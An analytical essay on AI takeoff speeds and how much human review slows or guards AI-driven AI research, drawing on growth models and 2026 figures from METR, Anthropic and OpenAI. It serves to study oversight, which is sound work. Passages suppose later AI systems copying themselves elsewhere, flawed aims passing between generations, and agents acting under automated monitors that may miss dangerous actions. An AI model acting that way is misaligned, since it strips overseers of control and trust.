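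How easily people fit into the process also depends on what AI is improving. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops: better software, better chip designs, and more chip factories. Training a new model takes about three months, putting a new chip technology into production takes many months, and building a factory takes years. A four-week review would add about 30 percent to the training cycle but less than 3 percent to a three-year factory build. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 50 percent for software alone, 75 percent with chip design added, and 90 percent with all three. These estimates set aside human bottlenecks such as regulation, so compulsory review would lower them, probably most for software.

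### A tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration

Ord's example of a takeoff that is dangerous without being explosive in shape is easy to work through. Suppose that capability doubles every year when people do the research:

A(t) = 2^t

If AI makes the whole process ten times as fast, capability follows the same curve with time running ten times as quickly:

A(10t) = 2^(10t)

A quantity that used to double every year now doubles about every five weeks, so after a year it is 1,024 times its starting level instead of twice. But its percentage growth rate jumped only once and then stayed constant, so there is no lasting feedback to keep accelerating it.

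People could review everything in this example. If each doubling is one generation, a generation that used to take a year now takes 5.2 weeks. That leaves room for a four-week blocking review if the machines do all the other work in about eight days. The reviewers might understand every system they approve. Outside the laboratory, a rival six months behind would be as far behind as a rival five years behind used to be, and in the two years it took to pass a law, there would be twenty years of progress at the old pace.

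Feedback could produce the same tenfold speed-up more gradually. Chan and colleagues work through a case with full automation in which software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Progress is ten times as fast after roughly 17 months, when a doubling takes about two weeks. A laboratory that stopped for a four-week review at every doubling would never reach that speed, because its pace would level off at about five times where it started. That would be a large sacrifice for a company, but the takeoff would still be very fast.

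### Whether removing people changes the growth law

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a self-improving AI would follow a different pattern of growth from anything before it. Yudkowsky thought a sudden, local jump in ability was likely, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his timescale as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

The argument rests on the distinction between using a technology and running on it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, asks what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old computers, or received computers from ten years in the future. He guesses that computing power would double every nineteen or seventeen months, respectively, instead of every eighteen. The change would be small because the engineers' own thinking sets the pace, even though they use computers.

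Now suppose the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design. As in Solomonoff's example, each doubling then takes half as long as the last: eighteen months, nine, four and a half. If y is the time the engineers experience and t is ordinary time, the growth equation changes from an exponential to:

dy/dt = e^y

This reaches infinity at a finite date. Yudkowsky didn't expect either the infinity or the uploaded engineers. He used the example to show how strong the feedback becomes. Chips from six doublings ahead would make the uploaded engineers 64 times as fast but would hardly help human ones.

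Hanson replied that a loop in which each factor encourages the next doesn't have to produce accelerating growth, and that Yudkowsky's model left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. Yudkowsky accepted the first point, that a process that feeds on itself can stall for a very long time if returns are poor enough. But *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that such a process should either stall or explode, because a takeoff at a speed people find comfortable would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. One commenter objected that the simplest growth equation has no such dividing line, since its growth rate can take any value. Another, Phil, pointed out that people would do all the early work, possibly for many years, and that even a very capable AI would rely for a time on people to build its parts.

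We can apply Phil's objection to Yudkowsky's example. Suppose that one of the original eighteen months is a check by biological humans, and that only the other seventeen months shrink as the chips improve. The doubling times are then 18 months, 9.5, 5.25 and so on, approaching one month. The first ten doublings take 44 months, compared with 36 if there is no human step and 180 if everyone works at human speed, so the check adds only eight months. The next ten doublings take ten months with the check and about a day without it.

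Yudkowsky was therefore right that removing people can change the growth law. While a human step of fixed length remains, growth in this example eventually becomes exponential again, as Hanson's caution would suggest, but at eighteen times the old rate. Keeping a small human step and removing it look similar at first, which makes it harder to decide whether the step is worth defending.

Hanson later restated the general case in *Foom Debate, Again*, arguing that until we see substantial self-growth by AI, our thinking about it should rest mostly on what we already know about growth. This is sensible advice for forecasting, but it helps less with deciding how much human review to keep, because the review may be gone by the time we have the evidence.

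### Whether mediocre self-improvement comes first

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano took over from Hanson as the leading defender of the gradual view. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that it is usually easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expects someone to build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is great at it. The mediocre AI would change the world a great deal, so the great one would arrive in a world that AI had already sped up.

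If that is right, there should be a period in which AI does a useful but limited part of the research and people do the rest. That would give them experience reviewing AI-built systems while mistakes still do little harm.

I think Yudkowsky had already given the best reply, which is that some machines do very little until the last part is in place. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet only humans build computers, which might mean that general intelligence has a threshold. *Hard Takeoff* offers this only as a light suggestion. Another example is a compiler (a program that turns code into a form computers can run), which can optimise itself once and become faster but doesn't then find a further improvement. Mediocre self-improvement like this could exist for decades without leading to the stronger kind or teaching anyone much about it.

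Progress in AI since 2018 has fit Christiano's view better on this point, because AI systems now do much of the work of AI development without having taken it over. But progress could be "gradual, continuous, fast, and terrifying" all at once. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast by Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. If Christiano is right, people would have some time to adjust their oversight, but not much.

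### How much of the process is human

According to agilecaveman, the dispute depends on how much of the work people do just before AI replaces them. If they do only a tenth of it, replacing them speeds up only "a 10% portion of a process", and the takeoff is slow. For example, if two researchers start long-running programs and check on them now and then, an AI that replaced them would still have to wait for the programs. But if progress depends on people who spend months thinking and arguing about ideas that take minutes to test, replacing them could speed it up greatly.

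The answer depends on whether the tenth is a share of the time or of the work. If people account for 10 percent of the time, removing them makes the process about 1.1 times as fast. If they do 10 percent of the work but take up 80 percent of the time, removing them makes it five times as fast. agilecaveman acknowledges that a few people might slow the process out of proportion to what they contribute.

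As the machines get faster, human work also takes up a larger share of the total time, as Amdahl's law implies. The argument that people are a small part of the process and won't be missed is therefore strongest early on, when removing them would gain little.

agilecaveman's other question is how easily anyone can tell whether a change to an AI is an improvement. Suppose that 1 percent of plausible changes are real improvements, and that an automated test recognises all of them but also passes 3 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 changes, it accepts 10 good ones and about 30 bad ones. If good and bad changes matter equally, the system gets worse, however quickly it works. A human reviewer who rejected more than two thirds of the bad changes, and kept the good ones, would turn decline into progress. In that situation the review speeds AI development up, and a laboratory that skipped it to save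 time would be making a mistake even by its own standards.

### Whether the label matters

Some of the danger comes from speed alone. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. A fast takeoff could also turn one country's modest military lead into a decisive one. Both dangers could arise even if capable people had examined and approved every generation of AI.

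The label "intelligence explosion" is a reasonable warning about speed but a poor one about people losing oversight, which can be dangerous even when progress is slow. A laboratory might take a year over each generation of AI, yet approve each one based on a summary that the previous AI wrote and nobody checked. This wouldn't be an intelligence explosion under any of the definitions above, but a flaw in the AI's aims could pass from one system to the next for a decade.

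An intelligence explosion would also be a poor trigger for a law. Ord argues that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because faster growth later can make up for weak growth now. Chan and colleagues, who call defining the term "tricky", want companies to report the pace of progress and the share of research contributions that come from AI. Regulators could use both figures without agreeing on a definition. They would also need to know how much time passes between reviews and how many planted faults the reviewers catch, since a company could report slow progress and still have reviewers who no longer understand what they approve.

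### A point of no return that nobody notices

Hastings-Woodhouse warns that we could "easily cross the threshold without realising", because new models surprise even their developers. That threshold is the point where AI becomes better than top engineers at improving itself. Crossing it isn't the same as losing control, but people could also fail to notice that they had lost control, even in a smooth takeoff.

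On path C, each generation takes one week and is 10 percent more capable than the last. Assume that reviewers can follow a new system only if it is less than ten times as capable as the last one they examined. The exact limit is arbitrary, but some limit must exist. At the review after sixteen generations, the system is 4.6 times as capable, and the reviewers can still follow it. The next review comes 32 generations later. The system passes their limit in the 25th week of that interval, with the same 10 percent gain as in any other week. By the next review, it is 21 times as capable as the last one they examined. Even then, they may not realise that it has passed their limit, because a system they don't understand can still pass all their tests.

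Whether that week was a point of no return depends on what the laboratory can still undo. It can go back if it saved the 24th generation and is willing to throw away eight weeks of work. It may be unable to if the later systems have copied themselves elsewhere, or if nobody on the staff can continue the research without them. The harm could come much later than the point of no return. agilecaveman makes the same distinction by defining a fast takeoff as one in which human decline becomes irreversible within a week, though the world needn't end that week.

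A laboratory could test for some of this without measuring intelligence. Every few months it could stop, restore an older version of its AI system, and ask its staff to explain what has changed since then and to continue the work from there. A growth curve would not show whether they still can.

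## Measurements of how fast AI development goes while people still run it

AI development at Anthropic has already sped up while people still direct it. The main evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

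### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen members of staff and took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's list of what it could see, which includes the benchmark scores of unreleased models, the computing power used for training, headcount, staff surveys and the cost of running AI agents. Anthropic held back a few items that it considered too sensitive.

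METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate that progress has doubled in speed applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true factor were close to 1.3 or 3.

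The result also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. A value of 1.1 would leave hardly any speed-up to explain. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

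METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of it. If so, Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help, instead of 1.9 times. But METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Most of the help came from AI that assisted people. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though they saw signs that this might change soon. The doubling therefore happened while people were still essential to the work.

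A possible rival explanation for the timing is that each company doubled its pace once, when it learned to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. Developers use this method to train reasoning models, rewarding them for solving problems, usually after working through them step by step. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, found that the best score across the industry began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models show a similar one only in late 2025.

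This seems to cast serious doubt on the 80 percent figure, but less on the doubling. A new training method should raise the pace once, whereas help from AI should keep raising it as the AI improves. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further recently, which favours its explanation, but a year of noisy scores is too little to settle the question.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement quoted by Scripps News, saying that details of what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgment, and METR's own team disagreed about how to read the evidence. The team had not expected a substantial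 acceleration, which probably counts in favour of the estimate. thezvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report understated the acceleration. A regulator who timed inspections by the published figures would therefore have inspected too rarely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

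### OpenAI's pretraining record

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large amount of data. The loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, gives the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics when it moved to a model that scored about 0.76.

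*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and five to six months at the new one.

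But a loss that falls seven times as fast doesn't mean that models become more capable seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss takes no account of the reinforcement learning that follows. Some of Kaplan's comparisons, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports, show how much that leaves out:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
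|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss, yet their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss and the second-lowest score. OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025 while their loss barely changed, so the record makes the earlier period look slower than it was and the recent change look more dramatic.

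OpenAI says the steep fall in 2026 came mostly from long-term investments in research and computing power and less from automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests more specifically that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare computing power to use. On this account, ordinary human work explains most of the change. gw doesn't claim to be sure, but thinks other explanations should have to do better than this one.

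Part of the jump may not be real. Toby Ord, whose growth models appeared earlier, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons between older and newer models. That change came almost two years before the break in February 2026, so it can't easily explain the break.

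OpenAI's record is therefore good evidence that a laboratory can speed up abruptly while people run it, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the speedup.

### Eight times the code, four times the output

Anthropic's figures for its own staff are well above a doubling. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase as in 2021 to 2024. In March, 130 employees estimated how much the Claude Mythos Preview model had raised their output, and the median answer was fourfold. According to The Decoder, the company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain and thinks the fourfold one is also somewhat high.

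Code is only part of research, and eight times as much code isn't necessarily eight times as useful. Claude's code at Anthropic was somewhat worse than people's in late 2025, and any later repair to it adds to the amount of merged code. When code becomes easier to produce, people also ask for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write before. METR (2026) likewise warned in July that it is difficult to infer research productivity from the amount of code.

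A simple economic model shows how much difference this makes:

Research output = C^s × W^(1 − s)

In a simple model, research output depends on the amount of useful code and on all other work. If coding has a weight of one third, output grows with the cube root of useful code, so eight times as much code doubles output when the other work stays the same. If AI's code is only half as useful per line, eight times as many lines gives four times as much useful code, and output rises by about 60 percent. Kwa (2026) uses standard models of this kind to argue that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual researcher at Anthropic can do. But the argument assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

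The staff estimates have a different weakness, since nobody sees how long the same work would have taken without AI. Someone who asks Claude for a chart may count the day it would have taken by hand as time saved, even though nobody would have spent a day on it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which software developers felt faster with AI but took 19 percent longer.

That result is too old to be strong evidence about current models. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment, it found that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it couldn't determine by how much. Developers had become reluctant to work without AI, and this affected which tasks they brought to the study. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Surveys avoid that problem and are cheap, so METR (2026) still considers them useful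 alongside other evidence, but it warns that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, Anthropic employees who used its strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double their estimate from a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

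### How much people hold progress back now

Suppose the staff were nevertheless right, and AI made their work 12 times as fast while the company as a whole became only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, AI would then have sped up about 55 percent of the original process, and the unchanged 45 percent would now take up about 91 percent of the time. With the fourfold estimate, the unchanged part would take up about two thirds of the time.

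The unchanged part would include time spent on meetings, decisions and human reviews, but also time spent waiting for computers to finish training runs and experiments. The published figures don't separate the two, so neither number measures only the delay that people cause.

Duplicated work might also explain the whole gap without any waiting, because AI agents that work in parallel probably repeat some of each other's work, as people do. If λ, the exponent that accounts for this in the earlier growth model, is one half, four times as much labour gives twice as much progress. A fourfold gain for the staff would then be consistent with a twofold gain for the company, and removing reviews would not close the gap.

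As long as AI can't handle the most important parts of training alone, the people who do that work contribute to progress, and a laboratory that dismissed them now would probably slow down. It could save time by dropping reviews that only delay finished work, but nobody outside the laboratories seems to know how long those reviews take.

### Which limits would remain without people

If AI did all the research, the first limit would be how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, measure this. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill report estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. All are above 1, so progress would speed up after full automation, but its speed would differ quite a lot across that range.

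If AI researchers don't duplicate each other's work, each doubling of software efficiency takes this fraction of the time that the previous one took:

Ratio = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, and at r = 1.9 it takes 0.72 times as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as in the example from Chan and colleagues, progress becomes ten times as fast after about three years at r = 1.2 and after less than fifteen months at r = 1.9. Duplicated work would lengthen both times. Three years is long enough to pass laws and train reviewers if people start early.

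Computing power is the second limit. AI can propose a million experiments, but somebody still has to run them on a finite number of chips. How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Suppose that computing power is fixed and the supply of AI researchers is unlimited. When thinking and computing are poor substitutes, research output has a ceiling:

Ceiling = a^(−σ/(1 − σ)) times the starting output

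Here a is the initial weight of computing power in research, and σ, which is below 1 in this case, measures how easily thinking can replace computing power. If a and σ are both 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers only doubles research output. If σ is 0.8 and a is still 0.5, output can rise 16-fold. If σ is 1 or more, output has no ceiling.

The evidence on σ, which measures how well thinking and computing power substitute for each other, is mixed. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to data from four leading laboratories. Thinking and computing power were good substitutes in one model but not in the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. METR saw no sign at Anthropic that computing power, data or a lack of new ideas would seriously obstruct progress in the next 12 months.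 But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it isn't confident in the result.

The July 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues is relevant to both limits. METR's *Notes* describe it as a model of whether the feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. Anthropic's doubling isn't enough to settle this, since AI could double the pace of research once and still run into either limit afterwards.

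Training time is the third limit, and the one that matters most for how much human review slows development. gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs, and removing people wouldn't make a run finish sooner. Laboratories can still produce new models more often than that, because some models need only smaller runs and several runs can overlap. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models about six weeks apart, one in July, one in August to September and one in September to October.

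The table shows what a laboratory would gain by ending a four-week blocking review of every generation:

| Machine time per generation | Time with review | Speed gained by ending review |
|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks, a long training run | 17 weeks | 1.3 times |
| 6 weeks, roughly the gap between Anthropic's recent models | 10 weeks | 1.7 times |
| 1 week | 5 weeks | 5 times |

While new generations of models depend on long training runs, human review adds fairly little to the total development time. It becomes a large share of that time only when the work done by machines gets much shorter, which may be happening. According to IT之家, Kaplan says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations of training compute, and many used far less. This is some evidence that progress doesn't need ever-larger runs.

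When computing power is a laboratory's scarcest resource, a blocking review that leaves the chips idle wastes it. The laboratory loses much less if it can use the chips for other experiments or to test the system under review. The review schedule then sets the laboratory back less than the table shows, provided that nobody uses the waiting time to build the next generation anyway.

Even with long training runs, each new model could be a large advance. Suppose AI researchers double software efficiency every two weeks, while each new model still takes 13 weeks to train. Each model would then incorporate six or seven doublings, making it about 90 times as efficient as the last. People could review every generation, but they would have much more trouble understanding what had changed.

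### Testing the case for a slow takeoff

Sceptics of rapid self-improvement can point to the difference between benchmarks and ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Their real tasks are messier than benchmark problems, and the tasks AI can reliably complete are much shorter than popular forecasts imply. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success at OpenAI also grew far more slowly than those forecasts predicted. If this continues, people will stay necessary for much longer than the benchmarks suggest.

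Other measurements partly support this. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in a well-known benchmark. METR also says one reason it might have overestimated Anthropic's acceleration is that its index focuses on tasks that are easy to check. So the 1.9 figure could be right for coding exercises but too high for the judgment calls that decide what a laboratory does next.

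Still, Naam's evidence is mostly about how much AI can do alone, and Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace with AI that mostly assists. An assistant that fails at long tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time on short ones. To show that progress isn't accelerating, sceptics would need a measure on which new models haven't been improving faster than before. The results of METR's alternative analyses vary enough to allow for that possibility, but its central estimate indicates that improvement has sped up.

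Sceptics have a stronger case about what comes next, because the evidence is consistent with a takeoff that takes many years. Twice the old pace is far below the tenfold speed-up in the AI Impacts survey question. The estimate also comes from one company over one year, and if nostalgebraist's explanation is right, there is little evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. The estimates of r assume full automation, which no laboratory has reached, and in one of Whitfill and Wu's two models, limited computing power could hold research back even then.

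But so does a much faster one, because the evidence doesn't settle how large r is or how easily thinking can replace experiments. The sceptics' evidence about messy work is a reason for a laboratory to keep its reviewers for now. If maintainers would reject half of the code that passes an automated test, a company that relied on the test alone would build its next model on a lot of code that a competent reviewer would have rejected.

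## Company records of how much people still do and check

Most of what outsiders know about the people still in the loop comes from figures that Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish in 2026. Both companies describe in fair detail how much of the work AI does. They disclose less about who directs that work and how closely anyone reviews it, and very little about how often people stop it.

### Who writes the code

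Until February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that entered Anthropic's shared codebase. That month the company launched Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run code on its own, and by May 2026 Claude's share had passed 80 percent. Anthropic considers this figure conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the rest includes code that other software generated. Its leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when they also count scripts and experimental code.

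The share of code lines that people write is a poor measure of how much they still contribute. An engineer might work out how a new training system should behave, write the 50 most important lines and leave the other 950 to Claude. That engineer would have written 5 percent of the code but made most of the decisions.

How often people have to step in is more informative. Over the year to May 2026, Anthropic's staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer will look like, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions in May, up from about 26 percent six months earlier. But another Claude judged these sessions, looking for tasks that clearly succeeded without the user having to correct anything, so a user who overlooked a mistake could have made Claude look more successful.

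One person can now be responsible for far more work than before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. If that engineer had spent every working hour that month checking the fixes, they would have had about 13 minutes for each. That may be plenty for a small repair but is probably too little for a change to how a model learns.

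### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October 2026 its agents completed, without a person's help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Suppose agents complete 50 percent of easy tasks and 5 percent of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rises from 40 to 91 percent, the share of tasks agents complete rises from 23 to 46 percent, even though the agents haven't improved. Such a large shift seems unlikely, and OpenAI's September figures suggest a shift toward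 harder tasks instead. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes researchers giving agents longer and more complex tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Watching a training run for signs of trouble is a form of review, so the agents are already better at one part of review than at much of the hands-on work.

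TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. If 46 of 100 tasks succeed and the rest look much the same, somebody has to check all 100 to find the 54 bad ones. At a 99 percent success rate, somebody would still have to check all 100 but would find only one bad one on average, and managers might start to question the expense. Companies are probably less likely to cut human review now, while agents fail often, than they will be once agents rarely fail.

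Researchers also have much less time for each agent. Between May and October, agent work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days for every calendar day. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once and more than a tenth were running at least 16. At the October rate, one researcher's agents do about 40 working days' worth of work in a week. A researcher who spent a 40-hour week only on checking would have one hour for each of those days. In May, they would have had more than eleven hours, enough to follow everything the agents did.

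### Who chooses the direction

Epoch AI's automation scale ranks work by how much direction AI still needs from people. At AL0, AI takes no part, and at the levels between AL0 and AL3, it only assists. In Mint's description of the upper levels, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would spot a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution with no human in the loop.

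Suppose a laboratory's model forgets its instructions during long tasks. At AL3, a researcher decides which tests to run, has the AI write each one, reads the results and chooses what to try next. At AL4, the researcher asks the AI to find the cause and fix it, and comes back later to a proposed solution. At AL5, no person has to notice the problem.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, applies this scale to Anthropic's own work. By August, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (AL4), and more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5. Mint reports that the AL4 share was under 1 percent in February, while Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, gives 1 percent in March. Both may be right, and both imply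 a rise of about 25 percentage points in half a year.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude judge assigned its automation level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

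According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. An AI judge that consistently overrated Claude would put the level too high but might get the trend roughly right. The trend may still be off because the task list describes what the company was doing in July, and could leave out work that people did in February and had since dropped.

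The jump to 26 percent may also exaggerate how suddenly things changed. If Claude was already close to AL4 on a quarter of the work in February, a small improvement would have been enough to bring all of that work to AL4.

A bigger limitation of the index for studying oversight is that AL4 includes every degree of supervision, from a researcher who rereads all the AI's code to one who skims its summary. Human review could shrink from days to minutes while the work stayed at AL4, and the work would count as AL5 only once review stopped entirely. The index is therefore much better at detecting a sudden end to human oversight than a gradual decline.

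This evidence is still better than some earlier evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether its models could do the jobs of entry-level researchers, but most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for them. The company relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

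Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could choose a research direction on its own. It asked various models what they would do next at 129 points in real research sessions where the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, then compared the models' suggestions with the researcher's choice. It judged the best model's suggestion better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

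These were some of the researchers' worst moments, though. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers get one decision in ten wrong, following the AI every time would improve on about 24 percent of their decisions. The advice would be far more useful to someone who already knew which decisions were going wrong.

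OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they named only people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. According to Infobae, staff who worked on later training and safety monitoring attributed every idea they named to people. Researchers may remember their own contributions better than the AI's, so these answers could understate its part. But the answers are consistent with OpenAI's usage data, in which agents rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security.

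### Who still reads the code

Anthropic's complaint that human code review had become a bottleneck is some of the best evidence that people were still seriously reviewing code in 2026, since a review that is only a formality doesn't take long. If everyone merges eight times as much code, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' changes needs eight hours to read them as carefully. The company can then hire more reviewers, let changes queue, read less carefully or give the reading to machines.

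Anthropic has done at least the last of these. The retrospective test of its automated reviewer, mentioned earlier, is encouraging because the bugs the tool would have caught had got past the company's engineers. However, the test covered only bugs that caused an incident, so it can't show how the tool handles faults that nobody has noticed. Anthropic also gives no figure for false alarms, and an engineer who gets ten false warnings for every real one may stop reading the warnings.

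### Thirty thousand agents and fifty cases a week

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. Mint reports that the monitor blocked roughly 21,000 actions that month, or about one in 47,000 of its more than a billion decisions. A second system reads the records afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people.

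At 50 cases a week, people would have received about 220 cases in August, or roughly one for every 4.5 million decisions. Working around the clock, 30,000 agents do about five million hours of work a week, so people see one case for every 100,000 hours. A single agent working continuously would take more than eleven years to do that much work.

These ratios don't measure all human checking at Anthropic. The 50 cases come from one system that looks for dangerous behaviour, and they don't include times when an engineer rejects a code change, a researcher questions a strange result or a manager decides against a training run. A decision is also a very small unit, perhaps just opening a file. If an agent makes 500 decisions while writing code and an engineer then reads the finished code, that one check covers all 500.

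The ratios show that people can't be the main safeguard against a bad action by an individual agent. Automated monitors now do that job, and people depend on them to pick out the right 50 cases. A low rate of blocked actions could mean either that the agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the monitors rarely recognise it.

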